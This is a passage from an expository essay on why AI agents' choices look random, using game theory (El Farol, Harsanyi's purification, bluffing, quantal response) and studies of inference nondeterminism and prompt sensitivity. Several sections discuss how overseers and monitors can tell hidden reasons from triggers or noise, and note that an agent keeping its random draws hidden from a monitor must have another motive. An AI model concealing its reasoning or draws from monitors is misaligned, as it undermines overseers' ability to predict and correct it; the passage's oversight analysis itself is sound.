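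In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight colored balls, where a copy got a ball only if the other did not reach for the same one. At temperature 0, they never finished within the ten-step limit, even when one was labeled Leader and the other Follower, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. At a higher temperature, they chose different balls on some steps, but not reliably. If two copies draw from the same probabilities, their chance of choosing different balls is at most 7/8 with eight balls left and 1/2 with two. Randomizing also made them worse at tasks where both had to choose the same ball. Across the full set of tasks, the success rate was 99.6 percent when each copy worked out a division of labor from the scene and its own label, compared with 71.1 percent when copies with the same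 information tried to predict each other.

A model can also choose to randomize for this reason. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, told models that they each belonged to a team whose members hold one of three roles and should not share a role with any of six neighbors. The models had no memory and could not communicate, but they could use a tool that drew a role at random with whatever weights they gave it. In one test, the member's role matched one neighbor's, and either of the other roles would have matched two or three. Claude Opus 5.5 switched after a weighted draw in 21 of 96 queries, while three other models almost never did. No model switched without the tool.

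When Wang asked for reasons in a separate set of queries, Claude Opus 5.5 explained every switch by saying that the neighbor with the same role sees the same situation, so the conflict remains if both stay. In a simulated team of 81, the model reached an arrangement without conflicts from both starting points, and members without a conflict never made a random draw. The other models got stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts. But neighbors in that simulation never moved at the same time, so the model's deliberate randomness helped for a somewhat different reason than the one it gave, by letting members accept a temporary increase in conflicts.

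### El Farol and the make-up of a population

The El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994, extends this to a crowd. People decide separately each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) adapts the problem for language models. The payoff is 1 for staying home, 10 for going if fewer than 70 percent attend, and −2 for going otherwise.

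Suppose 100 copies of one model play this game with no way to tell themselves apart. Each gets −2 if they all go and 1 if they all stay home. If each independently goes with probability 0.6, the average payoff is about 6.2. Assigning 69 of them to go and 31 to stay home would raise it to 7.2. As with the stop signs, randomizing achieves most of the gain that the missing information would allow.

This lasts only if the copies care about the group's payoff. When each copy goes with probability 0.6, the bar is rarely full, so a selfish copy would always go. In the equilibrium where selfish copies all use the same odds, each goes about 72 percent of the time. The bar is then usually too full, and each copy earns 1 on average, the same as it would by staying home.

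A mixed strategy can also describe the make-up of a population, as the assignment of 69 and 31 illustrates. "Go with probability 0.69" then means that 69 percent of the members always go and the rest never do. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites a result by Duncan Whitehead that players who learn from their payoffs in this game sort themselves into persistent goers and persistent abstainers. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes Arthur's original model, in which each person forecasts attendance with simple rules based on past weeks. No one randomizes in that model, and attendance hovers around the threshold because people's rules differ.

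An overseer can't tell these cases apart from average attendance alone, but could from individual records. Agents of fixed types repeat their choices, so total attendance stays constant. If 100 agents each attend independently with probability 0.6, their individual choices vary and attendance usually falls between 50 and 70. The population reading can't apply to copies with the same model, prompt and settings, because they have no fixed differences. It could apply to a market in which companies run different models or give them different instructions.

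### What an overseer can do about it

Randomness that makes up for missing memory is deliberate, but unlike the penalty kicker's, it doesn't depend on secrecy. The absent-minded driver's expected payoff is still 4/3 if everyone knows his odds and can see each coin flip. An overseer can therefore ask for the odds, log every draw and use a generator whose output the monitor can reproduce, without hurting the agent's performance. An agent that needs to keep its draws hidden must have some other reason for randomizing.

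The overseer can also supply the missing information, for example by giving the support agent a running count of its surveys, or each copy a number and a rule for using it. If the agent was randomizing because it lacked memory, it should now do better without randomizing. An agent that has the count and still randomizes is either failing to use the count or randomizing for another reason.

The support agent might not need chance. It could offer the survey to every customer whose account number ends in 7, which would also pick out about one in ten. Each choice would have a definite reason, but the choices would look just as random to a monitor who couldn't see the account numbers.

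## Randomness as hidden reasons: Harsanyi's purification theorem

Poker players can use their cards the way the support agent uses account numbers. A player who bets only on strong hands gives away the strength of every hand, so good players sometimes bluff, and they must do so unpredictably. Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, showed that a player can bluff at the right rate without ever choosing at random.

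### Letting the cards do the bluffing

Zollman describes a simplified version of their game. A bettor and a responder each put \$1 into the pot. The responder's card has a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which both players can see. The bettor's card has a number $x$, which only the bettor can see and which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The bettor can bet \$2 or check, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the responder can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the \$2. Unless the responder folds, the higher card wins.

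Suppose $y = 1/2$. The bettor then has the better card half the time and should always bet on it. With a worse card, the bettor should bluff just often enough that the responder gains nothing by calling. If the bettor bluffs with a fraction $f$ of the losing cards, the responder faces a bluff in $f/2$ of all hands and a real bet in $1/2$ of them. A call wins \$4 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses \$2 against a real bet, so it breaks even when

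$$4\cdot\frac{f}{2} = 2\cdot\frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives } f = \frac{1}{2}.$$

For other values of $y$ from 1/3 upward, the same calculation gives $f = (1-y)/2y$.

The bettor could toss a coin to decide whether to bluff with each losing card, or could bluff with every card below 1/4 and check with every card between 1/4 and 1/2. Either way, the responder faces a bet in three quarters of all hands, and a third of those bets are bluffs. Learning the second rule doesn't help the responder, who can't see the bettor's card. Bellman and Blackwell, quoted by Zollman, explain that "one allows the game, which furnishes a random card, to do the bluffing".

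The responder in this version has no hidden card, and would still need a coin or some other private detail to call half the time. If both players have hidden cards, neither needs a coin. In *On Games Involving Bluffing*, Bellman and Blackwell (1950) solved a game of this kind in which a first player who doesn't bet forfeits the \$1. When the bet is \$2, the first player can bet with every card above 1/4, and the second player calls with every card above 1/2. They had expected poker to require mixed strategies and reported "considerable surprise" that it didn't. They could not prove that every game in the class they studied has a solution in pure strategies, but they showed that, under mild assumptions, a pure strategy can approximate any mixed one as closely as one likes.

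The indifference problem remains, though, because the card determines what the bettor does without giving the bettor a reason to do it. If the responder calls half the time, a bluff wins \$2 as often as it loses \$2, so with any losing card the bettor earns the same from bluffing as from checking. Bluffing with cards between 1/4 and 1/2 would work just as well as bluffing with cards below 1/4.

### What Harsanyi proved

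The economist John Harsanyi found a way to supply the reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, he accepted the idea that players leave their choices to a randomizing device, but was puzzled about why players who are indifferent among several options would use the odds that the equilibrium requires rather than others.

His answer, published in 1973, starts from the fact that the payoffs in a game table are only approximate. A real player also has small inclinations toward some options, perhaps because of a passing mood, and other people can't observe them. Harsanyi represented these as small random amounts added to the payoffs. Each player knows their own amounts but only the distribution of everyone else's. The amounts are independent across players and vary continuously, so exact ties have probability zero. Almost every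 player therefore has one strictly best option and takes it, but the choice looks random to an opponent who can't see the private amounts.

Harsanyi proved that, in almost all games with finitely many players and options, every equilibrium is the limit of pure-strategy equilibria in games disturbed in this way, as the disturbances shrink to zero. "Almost all" means that if all the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exception would be zero. Game theorists call the result the purification theorem because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure choices that depend on private details.

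### The theorem in Foster's game

Foster's version of matching pennies is small enough to solve completely. Suppose Row gets an extra $\varepsilon a$ for playing Top, and Column gets an extra $\varepsilon b$ for playing Left, whatever the other player does. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Only Row knows $a$ and only Column knows $b$. Both know $\varepsilon$, which limits the size of these extra payoffs. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each player's private bonus or penalty is at most 0.1, while the game's other payoffs are 1, 2 and $k$.

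Let $p$ be the probability of Top from Column's point of view, and let $q$ be the probability of Left from Row's. Row prefers Top when

$$1 + q(k-1) + \varepsilon a > 2 - q, \qquad \text{that is, when } a > \frac{1-kq}{\varepsilon}.$$

The chance that $a$ exceeds a threshold $t$ between −1 and 1 is $(1-t)/2$, so

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{kq-1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Column prefers Left when

$$2 - p + \varepsilon b > 1 + p, \qquad \text{that is, when } b > \frac{2p-1}{\varepsilon},$$

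which gives

$$q = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2p-1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$q = \frac{1+\varepsilon^2}{k+2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon(k-2)}{2(k+2\varepsilon^2)}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $q$ approaches $1/k$ and $p$ approaches 1/2, their values in the mixed equilibrium. For $k = 4$, the numbers are as follows.

| Size of disturbance ($\varepsilon$) | Probability of Top | Probability of Left | Right's lead over Left, before Column's private amount |
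|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.251 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| Limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Row plays Top slightly more than half the time, which makes Right worth 0.05 more than Left to a Column player with no private leaning. A Column player therefore chooses Left only if their private bonus for it is more than 0.05, which is true of about a quarter of them. Each player takes whichever option is better for them, and the 25 percent is a proportion across many players that none of them is aiming for.

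The odds must stay close to these values. If Column played Left more than 27.5 percent of the time, Top's expected payoff would exceed Bottom's by more than 0.1, which is more than any private penalty could offset. Row would then always play Top, and Column would do best always to play Right, which contradicts the assumption. If Column played Left less than 22.5 percent of the time, Row would always play Bottom, and Column would do best always to play Left. The same reasoning confines Top to between 45 and 55 percent. This argument depends only on how large the private amounts can be, so the shape of their distribution hardly matters. If $b$ ranged from 0 to 1, so that every Column player had some liking for Left, the equilibrium odds would be 25.2 percent for Left and 53.7 percent for Top.

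This answers Harsanyi's question, but the private amounts have to stay private. If Row could see $b$, Row could match Column's choice every time and earn about 2.5 on average instead of about 1.75. Zollman concludes that the theorem supports using mixed strategies in models but weakens the case for actually randomizing. A player who always takes the best available option can still be unpredictable enough to stop an opponent from gaining an advantage.

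### Where the theorem stops

The exceptions to "almost all" involve exact ties. Suppose Top always gives Row 1, while Bottom gives Row 1 if Column plays Left and 0 if Column plays Right. Suppose also that Column always does better with Left. Bottom is then weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than Top and sometimes worse. But since Column plays Left, Row is indifferent, and every mixture of Top and Bottom is part of an equilibrium.

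If Row now has a small private payoff for Top that is as likely to be positive as negative, Row plays Top half the time, however small that payoff is. The original game also has an equilibrium in which Row plays Top 90 percent of the time, but Row would play that mixture only if the private payoff favored Top in nine cases out of ten. The hidden details alone determine the odds in this game, whereas in Foster's game the published payoffs determine the odds and the hidden details determine only which action is played each time.

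Ties of this kind almost never arise in a table of random payoffs, but they are common in games with several steps, because different plans often lead to the same outcome. An agent working through a long task is usually in a game with several steps, so the theorem's guarantee is less secure there than for a single choice.

Purification can also fail in repeated games. In the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When the game is repeated, some equilibria have each player randomize with odds that depend only on the previous round. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) disturbed the game by giving each player a new private payoff in every round. They found that, for almost all distributions of the private payoffs, these equilibria are not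 limits of equilibria of the disturbed game in which players remember only one round. If players in the disturbed game can remember the whole history, every equilibrium of the original game in which players always mix between both options can be purified.

A rough explanation is that players in such an equilibrium are indifferent after every history but must use different odds after different histories, and private payoffs drawn in the same way each round give them no reason to do so. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) proved a more general result in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, for games in which players move in turn and all but at most one remember only a limited stretch of the past. The only equilibria that survive purification in these games are Markov equilibria, where behavior depends on the past only so far as the past affects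 future payoffs. If an agent with a limited memory varies its odds according to an earlier event that no longer affects anyone's payoffs, small private payoffs are therefore a poor explanation of its behavior.

Harsanyi also assumed that the private amounts are independent. In a related branch of research, players have no private payoffs and instead act on outside signals, as Bellman and Blackwell's players act on their cards. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games*, prove that a pure strategy can approximate any mixed strategy in this setting, even if the signals are not fully independent and players have infinitely many options. But each player's signal must vary continuously when everything the other players see is held fixed. Two copies of a model fail this condition if both decide by the date in an identical prompt, because either copy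 could work out what the other will do.

The existence of a purified equilibrium also doesn't show that players would find it. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* examines a large population of learners with slightly different payoffs. In games with three options per player, learning sometimes leads to a mixed equilibrium, but whether the population stays there often depends on how the private payoffs are distributed. The shape of that distribution can therefore determine whether players reach the equilibrium in a larger game, even though it hardly affects where the equilibrium lies in Foster's game.

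### Reasons and triggers

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, object to explaining mixed strategies by details that the players regard as irrelevant. People usually give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to accept that deliberate behavior depends on a factor that is not a reason for it. Such behavior would also be fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often he chooses each action and make other people's beliefs about him wrong. Anyone who offers this explanation should also say which details matter, and economists who use mixed equilibria rarely do.

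The first objection applies to Bellman and Blackwell's bettor, whose card gives no reason to bluff, but not to Harsanyi's players, whose private amounts change what they stand to gain. The second also applies to Harsanyi's players, at least for a while. Suppose every Column player suddenly starts to like Left, so that $b$ now ranges from 0 to 1. The new equilibrium is close to the old one, as the earlier calculation showed. But until Row notices the change and Column responds to Row's new behavior, Column keeps the old threshold of about 0.5 and plays Left half the time instead of a quarter. A company that updates the model behind an agent could cause a similar jump in the agent's behavior, even if its task and incentives stayed the same.

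AI agents act on many details that an overseer may not see. The order of the files in a folder, a customer's exact words or the output of an earlier command can all affect what an agent does next. So can its own reasoning, and Foster notes that the providers of the commercial models in the study return only summaries of it. Suppose a support agent refunds one customer and refuses another with the same complaint. The account histories may fully explain both decisions, because the second customer has already had three refunds this year. The refunds would look random to an overseer who reads only the complaints.

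This example fits Harsanyi's explanation well because the account history bears on what the agent is supposed to achieve. Other details affect a model's choices but have no bearing on its goal. When models answered Foster's prompts without reasoning, the neutral letters that named the actions had large effects, although they didn't change the payoffs. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the third open-weight model, chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

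A letter that changes an agent's choice in this way is better described as a trigger than a reason. As with Harsanyi's hidden reasons, an observer who doesn't know about the letters sees a mixture, and one who does can predict the choices better. But Harsanyi's equilibrium odds come from players who respond optimally to what they know, and no such process keeps a letter's effect near the odds that would protect the agent from an opponent. Anyone who can write part of the prompt can also change the letters, while a customer can't easily change a record of past refunds.

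An agent could also use an irrelevant detail on purpose. The support agent that surveys customers whose account numbers end in 7 has a good reason to follow such a rule, though no reason to pick 7 over 3. Its overseer can find the rule in the instructions or ask for it to be written down. By contrast, a developer probably did not intend Nemotron to favor the letter Z.

One way to separate reasons from triggers is to change the stakes. In the disturbed game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no private detail can reverse a choice once one option leads by more than 0.1. An overseer can therefore make one option clearly better and see whether the detail still matters. If a letter still changes the choice when the other option is worth twice as much, the letter is not acting like a small private payoff. If its effect disappears, the test is less conclusive, because a meaningless bias can also work as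 a tiebreaker. (In Foster's experiment, the order in which the prompt listed the actions mattered mainly when the payoffs left a model indifferent, at least once it could reason.)

Foster also raised the base prize from \$10 to \$100 and then to \$1,000. If a player's private payoffs stay the same size, multiplying every prize by ten is the same as dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten, so purified play should move toward the equilibrium odds. Foster found no systematic movement toward them. This counts somewhat against Harsanyi's explanation for these models, but the prizes were imaginary, and a model's private payoffs might grow in proportion to the amounts in the prompt.

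Quantal response, a model of noisy choice in which agents make worse errors less often, can use the same equations but treat the hidden added amounts as mistakes. So a good fit to an agent's choices can't establish that these amounts are reasons. Establishing that requires finding the details and checking how they relate to the agent's goals.

### When the hidden detail is the agent's own reasoning

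Reasoning text is the most promising place to look for hidden reasons, but it doesn't exactly match Harsanyi's private payoffs. A player in his model learns their payoff and then acts on it, while an agent's reasoning can itself differ between runs with an identical prompt.

In both Django runs, for example, the agent's next command followed sensibly from the sentence it had just written. A monitor who read the reasoning as it appeared could have predicted the command, but nothing in the prompt indicated which sentence the agent would write.

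Whether this counts as acting for a reason depends on the content of the reasoning. Suppose that in one run an agent notices that a test takes an hour, so it inspects the code first, while in another run it overlooks this and starts the test. The choice in the first run has a genuine reason, since the hour matters to anyone who wants the task done quickly. But whether the agent noticed was still a matter of chance. Purification explains why the agent acted as it did given what it noticed, but not why it noticed it.

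In other cases, the reasoning may contain nothing that favors one action over the other. An agent that writes "I'll start with the first file" states a choice but gives no reason for it. A monitor can still use the sentence to predict the next step, so a successful prediction from reasoning text is weak evidence that the text contains the agent's reason.

### Predictions improve as the monitor sees more

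If hidden details explain an agent's apparent randomness, the randomness should shrink as the monitor sees more of them. In Foster's game with $k = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a monitor who knows only the equilibrium odds does best by predicting Top every time, and is right about Row 52.5 percent of the time. If the monitor also learns whether Row has a private bonus or a private penalty for Top, but not its size, it can be right 97.5 percent of the time, because Row always plays Top with a bonus and plays Bottom with all but the smallest penalties. A monitor who knows $a$ exactly will always be right.

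Seeing the relevant detail helps a monitor only if the monitor can tell that it is relevant. According to Zollman, some poker writers advise players to vary their play based on details such as how much money an opponent has or how long they themselves have been at the table. Opponents can see much of this information, but they will struggle to learn the rule if they don't know which parts matter. Similarly, a monitor may have an agent's entire prompt, which can run to thousands of words, and still not know that a file name determined what the agent did.

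This also makes it easy to find false explanations. With enough details, a monitor can always find some combination that separates ten past refunds from ten past refusals. The monitor should therefore write down the proposed rule and test it on new runs, preferably changing only the supposed reason. For example, it could give the agent the same complaint with and without the three earlier refunds. If the decision changes as predicted, and doesn't change when the monitor alters only the customer's name, the account history is a good candidate for the reason.

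Hidden details can't explain all the randomness in Foster's data. When Gemma 4 reasoned before playing Row at $k = 2$, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, so its choices looked random only to someone who didn't know the order of the options. But Qwen3.8, answering without reasoning, varied its choice even when the prompt was identical, and there was no further text for a monitor to read. The only relevant difference between those conversations was the random draw that selected the answer. A monitor who could see the draw could predict the choice without learning any reason for it.

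## Randomness as noise

When two runs differ only by a random draw, the difference may be noise, meaning variation that serves none of the agent's aims and isn't based on any of its reasons. The variation in Qwen3.8's answers to a fixed prompt in Foster's game looks like noise, since nothing suggests that the model gained by leaving the choice to chance. The effect of the letters J and F on its choices also looks like noise, but anyone who knows about the letters can partly predict it, so noise can be predictable.

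Noise can enter a language model's behavior through random sampling, tiny numerical differences in its calculations, or wording that is irrelevant to the task.

### Why a model can vary at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but an agent's results can still vary between runs. Across 60,000 runs of coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates varied between repeated evaluations at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. For one agent, the spread was 0.7 percent at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 percent at temperature 0.

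The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to compute each token's score. If two tokens are almost tied for the top score, adding in a different order can change which one the software picks.

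Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that the order of the additions changes mainly because batch sizes vary. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The text that one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Many developers had assumed that the order changes because the parts of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. But when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

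To measure the effect, the lab gave a version of Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then changed the software so that it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The change makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

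The differences can matter more when a model reasons at length. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in a model's early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes the measurements, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, all at temperature 0. It also notes that Thinking Machines Lab's solution works only within one type of GPU, so a company that runs the same model on two types can still get different texts.

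The same request can get different answers even when a server processes it alone. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a text and reuse them when the same beginning comes back, as it does at every step of an agent's run. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences between runs to this reuse, which changes how many tokens the model processes at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an optional deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang's developers switched off the reuse of stored calculations when they measured how much this mode slows processing, so an agent that relies on reuse may slow down more.

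Fixing the seed doesn't prevent any of these differences, because a seed controls only the sampling draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Rounding errors change a token's probability most when that probability is near 50 percent. If the gap between two tokens' scores shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the softmax formula changes a token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. A shift of 0.01 therefore changes a probability of 50 percent by about 0.25 percentage points and a probability of 99 percent by about 0.01 percentage points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this pattern on several types of GPU, with negligible effects on probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent and significant effects on those between 20 and 80 percent.

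### Wording that should not matter

Rewording a question often affects a model's answer more than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* by writing several versions of each test question with the same meaning. At temperature 0, repeating one version changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, while switching to another version did so in up to 16.4 percent.

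At temperature 0.7, random sampling also varies the answers, but wording still had a larger effect in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. On questions about common misconceptions, two answers by a small Qwen3 model differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also reports substantial inconsistency across wordings in tests of 13 models, even without random sampling.

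An overseer who repeats one prompt many times will tend to overestimate how reliable an agent is. When Faghih and colleagues used a different wording for each of five attempts instead of repeating one prompt, the chance that all five were correct fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The chance that at least one was correct rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points, so an overseer who repeats one prompt will also miss some of what a model can do.

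### Selten's trembling hand

In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating players' mistakes as slips of the hand. In his model, a player who means to choose one option has a small chance of choosing any of the others. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response when the others slip this way, for at least one pattern of slips whose probabilities shrink to zero.

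Slips can break the kind of tie where Harsanyi's theorem fails. In the earlier example, Bottom gives Row the same payoff as Top if Column plays Left, as Column always should, and 1 less if Column plays Right. If Column slips and plays Right one time in a hundred, Bottom's expected payoff is 0.01 lower than Top's, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which Row always plays Top.

In Foster's game, small slips don't change the equilibrium. If every option must have at least a 1 percent chance, the equilibrium probabilities of 1/2 for Top and $1/k$ for Left already meet that condition, so the players can keep to them. Selten's slips therefore can't explain why a player would choose Top more often as its prize grows. His definition also doesn't make slips that lead to larger losses rarer than those that lead to smaller ones.

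In a game with several moves, a slip usually affects one move and not the player's whole plan, so small error rates add up. An agent with a 2 percent chance of a slip at each step will slip at least once in about 45 percent of its 30-step runs, even if its plan is the same every time.

### Quantal response and a player's own prize

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a model in 1995 in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. They called it quantal response equilibrium. In its most common version, the logit version, a player chooses option $a$ with probability

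$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the option's expected payoff and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. At precision 0, the player chooses every option equally often. As precision rises, the probability of the best option approaches 1. With two options and precision 1, a player picks the worse option 27 percent of the time if it is worth 1 less than the better one, and 5 percent of the time if it is worth 3 less.

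The players' expectations are correct, in that each responds to the odds with which the other really plays. In Foster's game, Top is worth $kq - 1$ more than Bottom, and Left is worth $1 - 2p$ more than Right, where $p$ is the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. The two equations are therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(kq-1)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-2p)}}.$$

Solving them together gives the following odds.

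| Precision ($\lambda$) | Top, $k=4$ | Left, $k=4$ | Top, $k=8$ | Left, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 66% | 42% | 84% | 33% |
| 3 | 64% | 30% | 76% | 17% |
| 10 | 55% | 26% | 60% | 13% |
| Limit as $\lambda \to \infty$ | 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |

At precision 1, Row plays Top 66 percent of the time when $k$ is 4 and 84 percent when $k$ is 8, although the Nash equilibrium has Row at 50 percent in both cases. Row responds to its own prize because a noisy player's odds of choosing an option depend on how much more it is worth than the other. In a Nash equilibrium, Row mixes only if the two options are worth the same, so Column has to offset any increase in Row's prize completely. A noisy Row can mix even when Top is worth more, and a noisy Column offsets only part of the increase.

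When $k$ is 2 and precision is 1, both players choose each option half the time. If $k$ rises to 4 and Column doesn't react, Top's expected payoff is 1 higher than that of Row's other option, and Row plays Top 73 percent of the time. Column now does better with Right, but only by 0.46, so a noisy Column still plays Left 39 percent of the time. Top's lead then falls to 0.55 but doesn't disappear. If the players keep adjusting, they settle at 66 percent for Top and 42 percent for Left, with Top still ahead by 0.68.

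Row plays Top half the time at both ends of the table, so an overseer who sees only that even split can't tell a Row player who ignores the payoffs completely from one who plays the Nash equilibrium. Column's choices are more informative because they move from 50 percent toward $1/k$ as precision rises.

People and language models both play Top more often as its prize grows, but this doesn't show that noise is the cause, because a player who expects Column to choose at random would do the same. Foster's results with larger prizes are evidence against noise of a fixed size, as they are against private payoffs of a fixed size. If the noise is fixed, multiplying every prize by ten has the same effect as multiplying the precision by ten, so at $k = 8$ a Row player who starts at precision 1 would play Top less often, falling from 84 to 60 percent. But no tenfold increase moved any model's average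 by more than 4.4 points.

### The same equations as Harsanyi's

Quantal response and Harsanyi's disturbed game can be mathematically identical. Suppose Row's private amount for Top follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/(1+e^{\lambda t})$. Row plays Top when the amount exceeds $1 - kq$, which happens with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda(kq-1)})$. This is the quantal response formula. High precision $\lambda$ corresponds to small private amounts, and infinite precision corresponds to Harsanyi's limit.

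The two theories differ in what the added amounts mean. At precision 1 and $k = 4$, Top is ahead by 0.68 and Row plays Bottom 34 percent of the time. If Row chooses Bottom by mistake, Row loses about 0.23 per game on average. But if Row chooses Bottom because of a private payoff, Row loses nothing, since Bottom was better each time. An overseer who forced the agent to play Top every time would help it in the first case, as long as Column didn't adjust, and hurt it in the second.

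To tell the two cases apart, the overseer can look for a hidden detail that explains when the agent chooses Bottom, or check whether the agent corrects its choice when it gets a chance to reconsider.

### Why a model's scores are not payoffs

The softmax formula also has this form, with a token's score in place of the payoff and $1/T$ in place of the precision, but it applies to single tokens. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) notes that softmax has the same form as a well-known distribution in physics, but stresses that it gives a token's probability only conditional on the tokens before it. An agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, so a developer who sets the temperature need not be setting the precision of the agent's choice among actions, as a quantal response model would require.

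The scores also measure how likely each word is to come next, not its payoff. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that at temperature 1, a language model's probabilities approximate the distribution it was trained to learn. If "Top" and "Bottom" are equally common in a given context in the training text, equal scores are the correct prediction, even if Top has a far higher payoff. A model that then picks Bottom half the time is predicting correctly, though Bottom may be a poor choice for an agent.

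Developers usually then train agents by rewarding good results, which brings the scores closer to payoffs. A common form of this training includes a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their earlier values. The ideal result is a probability proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $p_0(a)$ is the earlier probability of a response $a$, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of this expression is $\ln p_0(a) + r(a)/\beta$. A response can therefore be likely because it earns a high reward or because it was already common, and we can't tell which from the final probability alone.

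### Success on one try and success every time

Even the best models can pass an easy task on one try and fail it on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four independent tries all right only about 89 percent of the time. The models were able to do the tasks, because they scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. The gap between that score and the consistency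 score ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least. These prompts probably exaggerate how inconsistent models are on easy tasks, because each group started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong.

An average score can hide such differences. Suppose one agent solves the same half of its tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50 percent. If each agent attempts every task five times, the second solves only about 3 percent of the tasks all five times, but about 97 percent at least once. For the first agent, both figures are 50 percent.

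Real models differ in this way too. Faghih and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama whose average scores on a general-knowledge test were within 0.1 points of each other. The older version was 10 points more likely to answer all five wordings of a question correctly and 9.3 points less likely to answer at least one correctly.

### Splitting failures into bias and variance

The agent that always fails the same tasks makes systematic errors, and the one with an even chance on every task makes inconsistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference to find out whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They used a standard identity from statistics:

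$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behavior scatters around that average. Variance's share of the total error has been called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same errors and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they scored every automatic check of the agent's program as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes a check with probability $m$, its average squared error splits as

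$$1-m = (1-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

Variance's share of this is $m$, so the error-incoherence of a single check is its pass rate. A check that the agent passes 95 percent of the time gets 0.95, and one that it passes 5 percent of the time gets 0.05.

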